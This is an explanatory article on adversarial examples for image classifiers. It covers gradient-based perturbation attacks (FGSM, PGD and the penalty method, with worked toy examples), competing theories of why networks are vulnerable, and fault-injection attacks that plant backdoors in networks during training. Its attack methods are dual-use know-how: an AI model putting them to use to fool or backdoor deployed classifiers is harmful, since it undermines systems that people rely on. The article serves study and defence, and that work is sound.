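# Adversarial examples, universal perturbations and the fooling images used in fault-based attacks on image classifiers

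## Image classifiers, input gradients and the places an attacker can tamper

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "goose" or "French bulldog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that the classifier gives a wrong label. The difference between the changed picture and the original is the perturbation, written δ. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the discovery of adversarial examples for deep neural networks to 2013. Later work found universal perturbations, where adding the same δ to different pictures changes the label of most of them.

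A smaller literature covers attacks on the hardware as well as the picture. The attacker first causes errors in the machine running the network, which alter the network, and then computes pictures that exploit the alteration. The two central papers, written by overlapping teams, compute these pictures differently. *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) solves linear constraints, while *DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient descent, the stepwise method that also trains networks. An attacker can often force a wrong label without any hardware error, so it matters how much of the success in these papers is due to the error.

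### From pixels to a label

A colour picture reaches the network as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue intensity of every pixel. Files usually store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, which attack papers often divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-19, a network designed at Oxford. It takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so its input x is a list of 150,528 numbers. VGG-19 is easy to follow because its layers run one after another.

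The early layers are convolutional. Each slides small filters across the picture, 3 by 3 pixels in VGG-19, and at every position computes a weighted sum of the numbers under the filter plus a constant called the bias. The result then goes through an activation function, here the ReLU, which passes positive values and sets the rest to zero. One unit of this kind, a neuron, computes

a = max(0, w·x + b),

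where w holds its weights, b is its bias and x is whatever the previous layer put out. Without the ReLU, a stack of such layers would collapse into a single linear function, and depth would add nothing.

VGG-19 has sixteen convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 512 in the last. The layers form five groups, each followed by a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 window. Together, the five steps shrink the grid from 224 positions on a side to 7. The remaining 25,088 numbers (7 × 7 × 512) feed into three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The last has 1,000 neurons, one for each class. The network has 144 million parameters in total.

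The 1,000 raw scores that come out are the logits, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability, and the attack literature calls that probability the classifier's confidence. For example, if a toy network with three classes produces logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the picture gets the first label. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. To change the label, an attacker has to change those differences so that another class has the largest logit.

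### One loss, two gradients

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is on a given picture. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss,

L = −log p_y,

where y is the correct class. If the first class is correct in the toy example, the loss is −log 0.665, about 0.41. If the second is correct, it is about 1.41. The loss approaches zero as the network puts all its probability on the right answer, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

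The gradient of L is the list of its partial derivatives, which give the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each quantity changes. The loss depends on the weights θ and on the picture x, so it has a gradient for each. Training keeps the pictures fixed and moves the weights downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ, x, y),

with η a small step size and the gradient averaged over a batch of pictures. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and moves the pixels. To make the correct label less likely, the attacker goes uphill:

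x ← x + α ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y).

To get a chosen wrong label t, the attacker replaces y by t and goes downhill instead.

A network with a single linear layer, z = Wx + b, makes the kinship plain. Write e_y for the list that has a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, which in the toy example is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). From this the chain rule gives

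∇_W L = (p − e_y) xᵀ and ∇ₓ L = Wᵀ (p − e_y).

The attack uses the weights to set how far each pixel moves, just as training uses the pixel values to set how far each weight moves. Deeper networks add more factors to the product, and a ReLU contributes a factor of 1 where its input was positive and 0 where it was negative. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers and can compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels in one pass. An attacker who has the weights can therefore find which way to change each of the 150,528 pixel values with roughly as much computation as one training step on one picture.

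The attacker can also replace cross-entropy with any differentiable function of the network's internal values. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues use one that measures the outputs of a hidden layer.

### Size of the change, aim of the attack, knowledge of the network

An attack that may rewrite the picture completely is uninteresting, since the attacker could simply submit a photograph of the target class. Most work therefore limits the size of δ. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length,

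‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²),

and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

A common L-infinity limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. It allows an attacker to change every number in the picture by up to 8 levels, so an intensity stored as 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If all 150,528 numbers change by the full 8/255, the L2 norm of the perturbation is about 12.2. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of only 1, but the L-infinity norm is also 1, about thirty times the limit. Calling a perturbation "small" therefore means little unless the norm is known. The ImageNet experiments that Akhtar and Mian (2018) survey in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* include L-infinity limits from 2 to 32 levels out of 255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, warn that no such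 distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen label, the target class, which is harder. The difficulty depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. They also warn that if a classifier is right on 80 per cent of pictures, an attack using the easiest target needs no change to the other 20 per cent, because the classifier already mislabels them.

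Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute ∇ₓL directly, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees confidences or logits and can estimate the gradient from them, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute network and use full knowledge of it to craft images that may also fool the target.

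The fault papers assume close to white-box access. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues assume an attacker who has the infected model's weights and code. Breier and colleagues assume the attacker has only the weights needed to compute the inputs of the faulted neurons. The attacker might recover these weights through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation, such as its power consumption. NIST would class this partial knowledge as gray-box.

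### Input, stored weights, running computation

The attacks described so far change only the network's input. An attacker can also disturb the memory that stores the network's weights or the processor that runs its layers. Fault injection means deliberately disturbing hardware so that it stores a wrong value or executes a program incorrectly. The technique comes from attacks on cryptography, where a single fault during encryption can be enough to reveal an entire secret key, according to Breier and colleagues. An attacker with physical access can use lasers, electromagnetic pulses, or glitches (brief disturbances) in the supply voltage or clock signal. Some methods work remotely, through software that misuses the processor's power management.

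A bit flip changes one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or back. The damage depends on which digit flips. Many compact networks store each weight in eight bits, so the number 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the last bit makes it 4, while flipping the first makes it −123 under the usual convention for signed numbers. The best-known way to flip bits remotely is Rowhammer, in which rapid repeated access to one area of a memory chip flips bits in the area next to it.

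An instruction skip makes the processor pass over one step of a program without changing any stored weights. The code for a ReLU contains a jump that depends on the sign of the input, and skipping that jump can force the output to zero whatever the input. *FooBaR* and *DeepBaR* both rely on this fault, called a ReLU-skip, though both simulated it in software.

A flipped weight stays wrong until somebody reloads the model, whereas an instruction skipped during inference affects only one computation. A skip during training has a lasting effect, because the faulty output changes the loss and therefore the gradient used to update the weights. An integrity check that compares the stored model with a trusted copy can catch a bit flip made after training, but not a training fault, because the trusted copy also comes from the faulty run.

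Martínez-Mejía and colleagues argue that instruction skips are also the more practical threat. They write that most Rowhammer attacks on networks target compact models with low-precision weights, which usually run on embedded devices that lack the type of memory Rowhammer needs. This argument is reasonable for deployed networks but applies less to training. Breier and colleagues put the cost of glitching equipment below 100 dollars, but they concede that training generally takes place on powerful servers with limited physical access, so an attacker would normally need a remote method.

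In these papers, attackers use faults to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a network shows only when a particular input or condition, the trigger, is present. The usual way to plant one is to poison the training data, for instance by stamping a small pattern on some pictures and giving them all the same false label. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only kind that needs control of both training and test data. The *FooBaR* attacker does not fit that description, because they leave the training pictures untouched, watch which class is passing through the network, and inject faults only when it is the target class. NIST's list of six attacker capabilities includes control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code, but not the ability to cause hardware faults. NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity.

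### The datasets and networks

*FooBaR* uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 grey pixels. *DeepBaR* works mainly with the 2012 competition version of ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for validation. An MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers, and an ImageNet input is almost two hundred times as large, so a method that works on one may well fail on the other.

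*DeepBaR* attacks three ImageNet networks. VGG-19 is the single-file design already described. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so that a block computes F(x) + x instead of F(x). It needs 3.8 billion multiply-and-add operations per picture, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19. DenseNet-121 has 121 layers and extends the use of shortcuts so that each layer in a block receives the outputs of all the layers before it in that block.

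Martínez-Mejía and colleagues report that, without any attack, VGG-19 is 72.38 per cent accurate, ResNet-50 76.13 per cent and DenseNet-121 74.43 per cent. The models therefore mislabel about a quarter of unaltered photographs, which inflates any attack success rate that counts every wrong label.

### Two meanings of "fooling image"

The phrase "fooling images" has an older use. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) applied it to pictures that look like static or abstract patterns to a person but that a network labels as a familiar object, often with more than 99 per cent confidence. Such a picture need not start from a photograph, and nobody has tampered with the network.

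The fault literature defines "fooling image" using two versions of the same network, a benign model trained without faults and an infected model trained with them. A fooling image is an input computed so that the infected model gives the target class. The attacker usually starts from an existing picture, called the base pattern, which may be a photograph from the test set or something unrelated to the task, such as a computer icon submitted to a network that reads digits. Depending on the method, the result can look like an icon under heavy noise or a nearly unchanged photograph. From here on, "fooling image" has this meaning, and the pictures of Nguyen and colleagues are called "unrecognisable images".

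A fooling image can meet the definition without depending on the fault, since the benign model might also assign it to the target class. In *FooBaR*, Breier and colleagues call an attack non-trivial if the benign model assigns the image to any class other than the target. In *DeepBaR*, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues use a stricter condition, "successful validation", which requires the benign model to still give the image the label of its base pattern. For example, a photograph of a goose that the infected model labels an owl and the benign model labels a bulldog would meet the first condition but not the second.

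## Why a small pixel change can alter the label

The gradient of the loss shows an attacker which way to change each pixel, but it does not explain why such small changes are enough to alter the label. Researchers have proposed several causes since 2013. Each fits part of the evidence, and they overlap more than the papers' titles suggest.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a picture. On every network they tested, they found a change for each picture that was hard to see. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Across 64 pictures, the root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two levels out of 255.

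The direction of a pixel change matters far more than its size, so random changes as small as adversarial ones almost never alter the label. On MNIST, a small network with two hidden layers made no errors on its training digits. Changes computed to cause errors, averaging 0.058 per pixel, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 produced an error rate of only 5 per cent.

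Perturbations computed for one network also sometimes fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations computed for the first network fooled the second in only 5.9 per cent of cases, but in 43 per cent when scaled up to 0.1 per pixel. Random noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7 per cent, barely higher than the rate on clean digits.

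"Intriguing properties of neural networks" explains adversarial examples only by analogy with the rational numbers. A number picked at random is practically never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Adversarial examples might likewise be so rare that the test set never contains one, even though one lies next to every picture in it. The analogy doesn't explain how training would produce such an arrangement. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that classifiers with no hidden layers have the same weakness. Such a classifier separates any two classes with a flat boundary, which leaves no room for scattered pockets of adversarial examples.

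### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the flat case. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, so adding δ to the picture moves the score by w·δ. Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. Each term wᵢδᵢ is then largest when δᵢ equals ε with the same sign as wᵢ. This gives

δ = ε·sign(w) and w·δ = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

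The L1 norm of w, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any single pixel stays at ε.

An input image for VGG-19 has 150,528 pixel values. If every weight has size 0.01 and an attacker changes each value by 2/255 (two levels on the usual scale), with signs chosen so that the effects add up, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8. Softmax turns a difference of 11.8 between two logits into odds of more than 100,000 to 1. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is 0.01 × (2/255) × √150,528, or about 0.03. Random noise therefore has little effect, while the computed change moves the score √n times as far, where n is the number of pixel values (here, about 388 times).

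Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks share this weakness because their designers keep them close to linear. ReLUs and similar units are easy to train because they behave linearly over much of their input range. If that is right, a perturbation rule made for linear models should also fool deep ones. They replaced the weights w in that rule with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the fast gradient sign method, and tested it on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A classifier without hidden layers mislabelled 99.9 per cent of the altered digits. A deep network mislabelled 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. The change to each pixel is large, but the digits stay readable because they are nearly pure black and white.

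They also changed an image of one digit steadily along the computed direction and recorded all ten logits. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions rather than small pockets, and a second network could easily share those regions. When the deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 54.3 per cent for the deep network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear because it responds only to inputs near a learned centre.

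### The distance to the boundary

The same algebra gives the shortest change that can alter a label. Take a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of g(x) = w·x + b. To reach the boundary, where g is zero, δ must satisfy w·δ = −g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, so no δ shorter than |g(x)|/‖w‖₂ will do. The perturbation

δ = −g(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

has exactly this length and lands on the boundary. The L2 distance from the picture to the boundary is therefore |g(x)| / ‖w‖₂. If the attacker's limit applies to the largest single change instead, the distance is |g(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

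With the weights from the example, ‖w‖₂ is about 3.9 and ‖w‖₁ is about 1,505. An image with a score of 5 is therefore 1.3 from the boundary in L2 norm and 0.0033 in L-infinity norm, which is less than one level out of 255.

In a deep network the gap between two logits takes the place of g, and the gradient of that gap takes the place of w:

distance ≈ |z_y − z_k| / ‖∇ₓ(z_y − z_k)‖₂.

With 1,000 classes there are 999 such estimates for each picture, and an untargeted attacker needs only the smallest. The formula is exact only if the gradient stays the same on the way to the boundary, which in a ReLU network means that no ReLU switches between zero and positive. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that pictures and their adversarial versions usually lie in different linear regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction.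 The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. It certainly falsifies a strict reading, on which the network is exactly linear around each picture. The looser claim, that many small effects add up, can still hold if the gradient changes slightly many times along the path. Because the formula is only an estimate in practice, an attack that relies on it has to recompute the gradient as the picture changes.

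Szegedy and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which each layer of AlexNet can stretch a difference between two inputs. The factors range from 2.75 to 11, and their product across the eight layers, roughly 790,000, is an upper limit on how much the whole network can stretch a difference. A small enough limit would prove that no nearby adversarial example exists. This one is too large to be useful, and it doesn't prove that such examples exist either, because an actual perturbation may not be stretched by the maximum at every layer.

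### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the linear explanation. Their first objection is that the score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to the score. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s. Changing the label of 99 per cent of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having more than 50 times as many pixels did not make the classifier more fragile.

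The experiment shows that having many pixels is not enough by itself to make a classifier vulnerable, but enlarging a picture is a special case because the new pixels repeat their neighbours. The score and the perturbation's effect on it therefore grow together. If the signs of the weights are instead unrelated to the picture, the terms of w·x partly cancel, as they do for random noise, and the score grows only with √n. In the example with 150,528 weights of size 0.01, the picture would typically contribute a score of about 2, while the attack shifts the score by 11.8. Whether high dimension makes a classifier more vulnerable therefore depends on how its weights line up with the pictures.

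Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, so linearity is not sufficient to produce them either. The left half of every picture is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so changing its answer requires repainting the right half, which would also change the label a person would give.

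One explanation is that real pictures occupy a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values. Training fixes where the class boundary cuts through that slice, but hardly constrains the boundary's angle outside it. Suppose every picture has two coordinates, where the first separates the classes and the second is always zero. Each picture then gets the same score from the classifier g(x) = x₁ as from g(x) = x₁ + 10x₂. For a picture with x₁ = 1, the distance to the boundary is 1 under the first classifier and 1/√101, about 0.1, under the second. The extra weight doesn't reduce accuracy, but it increases ‖w‖₂, the length of the weight vector, and so brings the boundary about ten times closer.

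Real data vary at least a little in every direction that training uses, so tilting the boundary changes the label of some pictures, though the number can be tiny. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data have a variance of 1 along one axis and one millionth along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the points.

On MNIST, Tanay and Griffin controlled the tilt through regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. They measured the angle between the trained boundary and a reference boundary halfway between the average 3 and the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees under strong regularisation and about 83 degrees under weak regularisation. The weakly regularised classifiers overfitted, with training error approaching zero while test error rose. Their adversarial perturbations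 were small and looked like static, as they do for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore conjectured that adversarial examples in deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting, but admitted that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks well enough to check.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the tilting account by conjecturing that training a network on adversarial examples removes the tilt. Overfitting is the more doubtful part of the account. An accident of one training set should not reappear in a network trained on a different one, yet perturbations do transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. A more direct test trained networks on the perturbations themselves.

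### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the perturbations contain real information about the image classes. Photographs of cats may differ from photographs of dogs in faint patterns that people overlook. A network trained only for accuracy will use those patterns like any others, and an attacker can then alter them with small pixel changes.

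For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0. It is robust if it still correlates with the label under the worst allowed perturbation δ of each picture, so that the average of the minimum of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed δ is at least some γ > 0. A useful feature that fails this second condition is called a non-robust feature.

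Their first experiment tried to filter these features out of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started with a network trained on attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of this robust network responded to it in nearly the same way as to the training picture. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Anything the robust network did not respond to now came from the unrelated picture and carried no information about the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both sets in the normal way. The attacks in the table change the picture by at most ε in L2 norm.

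| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Normal training on the filtered pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Normal training on the control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data thus gave a normally trained network a fair amount of resistance, though much less than adversarial training does. The result also held for networks with a different design from the one that produced the pictures, so the pictures did not simply encode that network's weights.

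The second experiment bears on overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues computed a targeted perturbation for every training picture and then relabelled the picture with the target class. The CIFAR-10 perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, which is about two of the 256 levels per pixel value if spread evenly. A slightly altered dog might be labelled "cat", so the entire set looks mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on normal photographs with correct labels.

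With targets chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, and 87.9 per cent on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In a harsher variant, every class had a fixed wrong target, so that all altered dogs were labelled as cats, for example. A network that learned to recognise the visible dog would then mislabel real dogs. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the reduced ImageNet. The networks must have learned something about real cats from perturbations that no person would connect with cats, so the perturbations could not have been only artefacts of overfitting.

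The relabelling experiment counts against Tanay and Griffin's conjecture about overfitting, but it is compatible with their geometry. A direction along which pictures vary little but which still helps to separate the classes is effectively a non-robust feature. Tanay and Griffin recognised that tilting the decision boundary along such a direction could improve accuracy while reducing robustness. They thought the perturbations that fool deep networks came from tilt that doesn't improve accuracy, but the experiment suggests that much of the tilt is useful.

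Gabriel Goh, in a published discussion of the paper, showed that the experiment's perturbations leak a little robust information into the set with random targets. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the leak accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. It cannot explain the variant with fixed targets, where robust information points to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. They claim that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples and do not rule out others. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples that don't come from non-robust features "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights that involve no feature of the data.

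*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features are fragments of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the features are useful in any general sense. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations of pictures from them alone. This is a stricter standard than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who required only that the features help to predict the label.

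### Features that share space inside the network

More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. Researchers often model a feature inside a network as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with n outputs has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If it has to represent more features than that, some directions must overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Reading off feature j then gives

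aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction. The second term is interference. It stays small on ordinary pictures, because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading of the target by 0.5. It is Goodfellow's sum of many small terms again, with features in the place of pixels.

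In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurs, since a network can pack rare features more tightly. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from one marked dip. Adversarial training reduced that number.

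Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they measured it indirectly by how well a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's outputs into rarely active features, could reconstruct those outputs. Reconstruction was better for versions of ResNet18 with more adversarial training, which suggests that they had less superposition. This supports the idea that robustness affects superposition, but the explanation requires superposition to affect robustness, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they could not test in real networks.

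*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) predicts what an attack should look like if superposition is responsible. In its synthetic task, each class has its own input numbers, the correct label is the class with the largest total, and a linear network must pass the information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. To push the label from class j to class k, the best L2 perturbation changes the inputs of every class i in proportion to |wᵢ·(w_k − wⱼ)|, where wᵢ is the direction in which the network reads class i. Because these directions overlap, the attacker can change the label partly through the inputs of unrelated classes, for which this quantity would otherwise be zero.

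Gradient attacks closely matched the predicted perturbation, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. This match is limited evidence for the role of superposition, because the best perturbation in a linear network is the gradient of the logit gap, which a gradient attack should find with or without superposition. The transfer results are stronger evidence. As the arrangement of features in separately trained networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5 to 98 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted patterns in image classifiers, mostly ones to which they had added a narrow layer. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

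The superposition and non-robust-feature explanations can both be true. Gorton and Lewis read the relabelling experiment as evidence for superposition, since a perturbation that works through interference activates features that are useful elsewhere. It is still disputed whether a remedy would have to change the data or the network. Any accurate network will tend to acquire a weakness that comes from its training data, whereas a network with more capacity could in principle avoid one caused by superposition.

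### Human viewers

People and networks fail on different inputs. When Szegedy and colleagues added heavy random noise to MNIST digits, people could hardly read the results, but the network still labelled 51 per cent of them correctly. Tanay and Griffin challenged anyone worried about adversarial examples for humans to generate some.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the definition of an adversarial example depends partly on people, because people decide which changes count as small. Using a faint pattern that predicts the label lowers a network's training loss, just as using a tail or a pair of ears does. On their account, when a network is trained only for accuracy, nothing in its training discourages the use of such patterns, and adversarial examples look strange to people because people do not use these patterns.

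## Computing a perturbation for a single image

If a class boundary is flat, a formula gives the shortest perturbation. The boundaries of a deep network are curved, so an attacker has to search by computing a gradient, taking a step, checking the label and usually repeating the process. The standard methods differ mainly in how they limit the size of δ and in which function they take the gradient of.

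### Two ways to state the problem

In the smallest-change form of the problem, the attacker looks for the shortest perturbation that alters the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Here C(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x, and the last condition keeps the result a valid picture. In the fixed-size form, the attacker sets a limit ε beforehand and does as much damage as possible within it:

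maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

A smallest-change attack produces a distance for each image, while a fixed-size attack produces a success rate for a given ε. The fixed-size problem is easier to solve because the loss L changes smoothly with the pixels, so its gradient can guide the search. A smallest-change attack has to replace the predicted label with a smooth function, because the label stays constant as the pixels change and then jumps.

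A toy classifier with three pixels and two classes, A and B, is small enough to check by hand. Let

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.2

be the logit of A minus the logit of B. The picture x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) has g = 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.7, so its label is A. The weights (2, −1, 0.5) have an L2 norm of √5.25, about 2.291, and an L1 norm of 3.5. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has an L2 length of 0.7/2.291, or about 0.306. If the largest single change is what counts, the answer is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2 per pixel.

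### Trading length against loss

Szegedy and colleagues attacked the smallest-change form by turning the condition on the label into a penalty. With the length squared, as Carlini and Wagner restate it, the attacker solves

minimise c‖δ‖₂² + L(θ, x + δ, t) subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i,

where t is the label the attacker wants. The constant c sets the price of length. For each c, Szegedy and colleagues ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, in a version that keeps every variable within fixed bounds. An outer search then adjusts c.

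In the toy example the target is B, and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(g)). With c = 3, the penalty on length is too strong: the best δ only reduces g to about 0.22, and the label stays A. With c = 1, g falls to about −0.37, but δ has a length of 0.47, about 50% longer than necessary. At c = 1.875 the solution is exactly on the boundary, with a length of 0.306. Because c multiplies the length, the shortest successful δ comes from the largest c that still works, although Szegedy and colleagues describe the outer search as one for the smallest c.

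The penalty method only approximates the true minimum, because the loss of a deep network isn't convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). With a convex loss, it would find the minimum exactly. The approximation was good enough to produce the barely visible changes of 2013, but the attack was slow because every value of c needs a full optimisation.

### Steps along the sign of the gradient

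The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only one gradient. It works on the fixed-size form with an L-infinity limit, and its perturbation is

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

For the toy picture, the gradient of the loss is −0.332 × (2, −1, 0.5). The method uses only its signs, (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.25 the picture becomes (0.25, 0.55, 0.15) and g falls to −0.175, so the label changes to B. Because g is linear, no other perturbation within the limit could push it lower. However, the step has an L2 length of 0.433, well above the minimum of 0.306. Carlini and Wagner stress that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change.

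Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the linear case on a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network mislabelled 87.15 per cent of images at ε = 0.1 and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent. In their best-known example, the ImageNet network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a step of ε = 0.007, which changes each pixel value by less than two levels out of 255.

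A single step goes wrong when the gradient changes on the way. Suppose the toy classifier has one more ReLU, which switches on when the second pixel exceeds 0.42:

h(x) = g(x) + 3·max(0, x₂ − 0.42).

At the original picture, x₂ is 0.3, so h has the same value and gradient as g. The sign step of 0.25 raises x₂ to 0.55, which switches the ReLU on and adds 0.39. The result is 0.215, and the label stays A.

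Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δ ← Π(δ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y))).

The projection Π moves δ to the nearest perturbation within the limits. With an L-infinity limit, it clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε and every pixel of the perturbed image to the range from 0 to 1. The table shows PGD on h with ε = 0.25 and α = 0.1.

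| Step | Picture | h |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.30, 0.40) | 0.700 |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.40, 0.30) | 0.350 |
| 2 | (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) | 0.240 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.40, 0.15) | −0.025 |

The second step switches the ReLU on. The gradient for x₂ then changes sign, the third step lowers x₂ again, and the label becomes B. A fourth step would raise x₂ and change the label back to A. PGD can therefore overshoot, and implementations such as the one in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) keep the perturbation with the highest loss found at any step.

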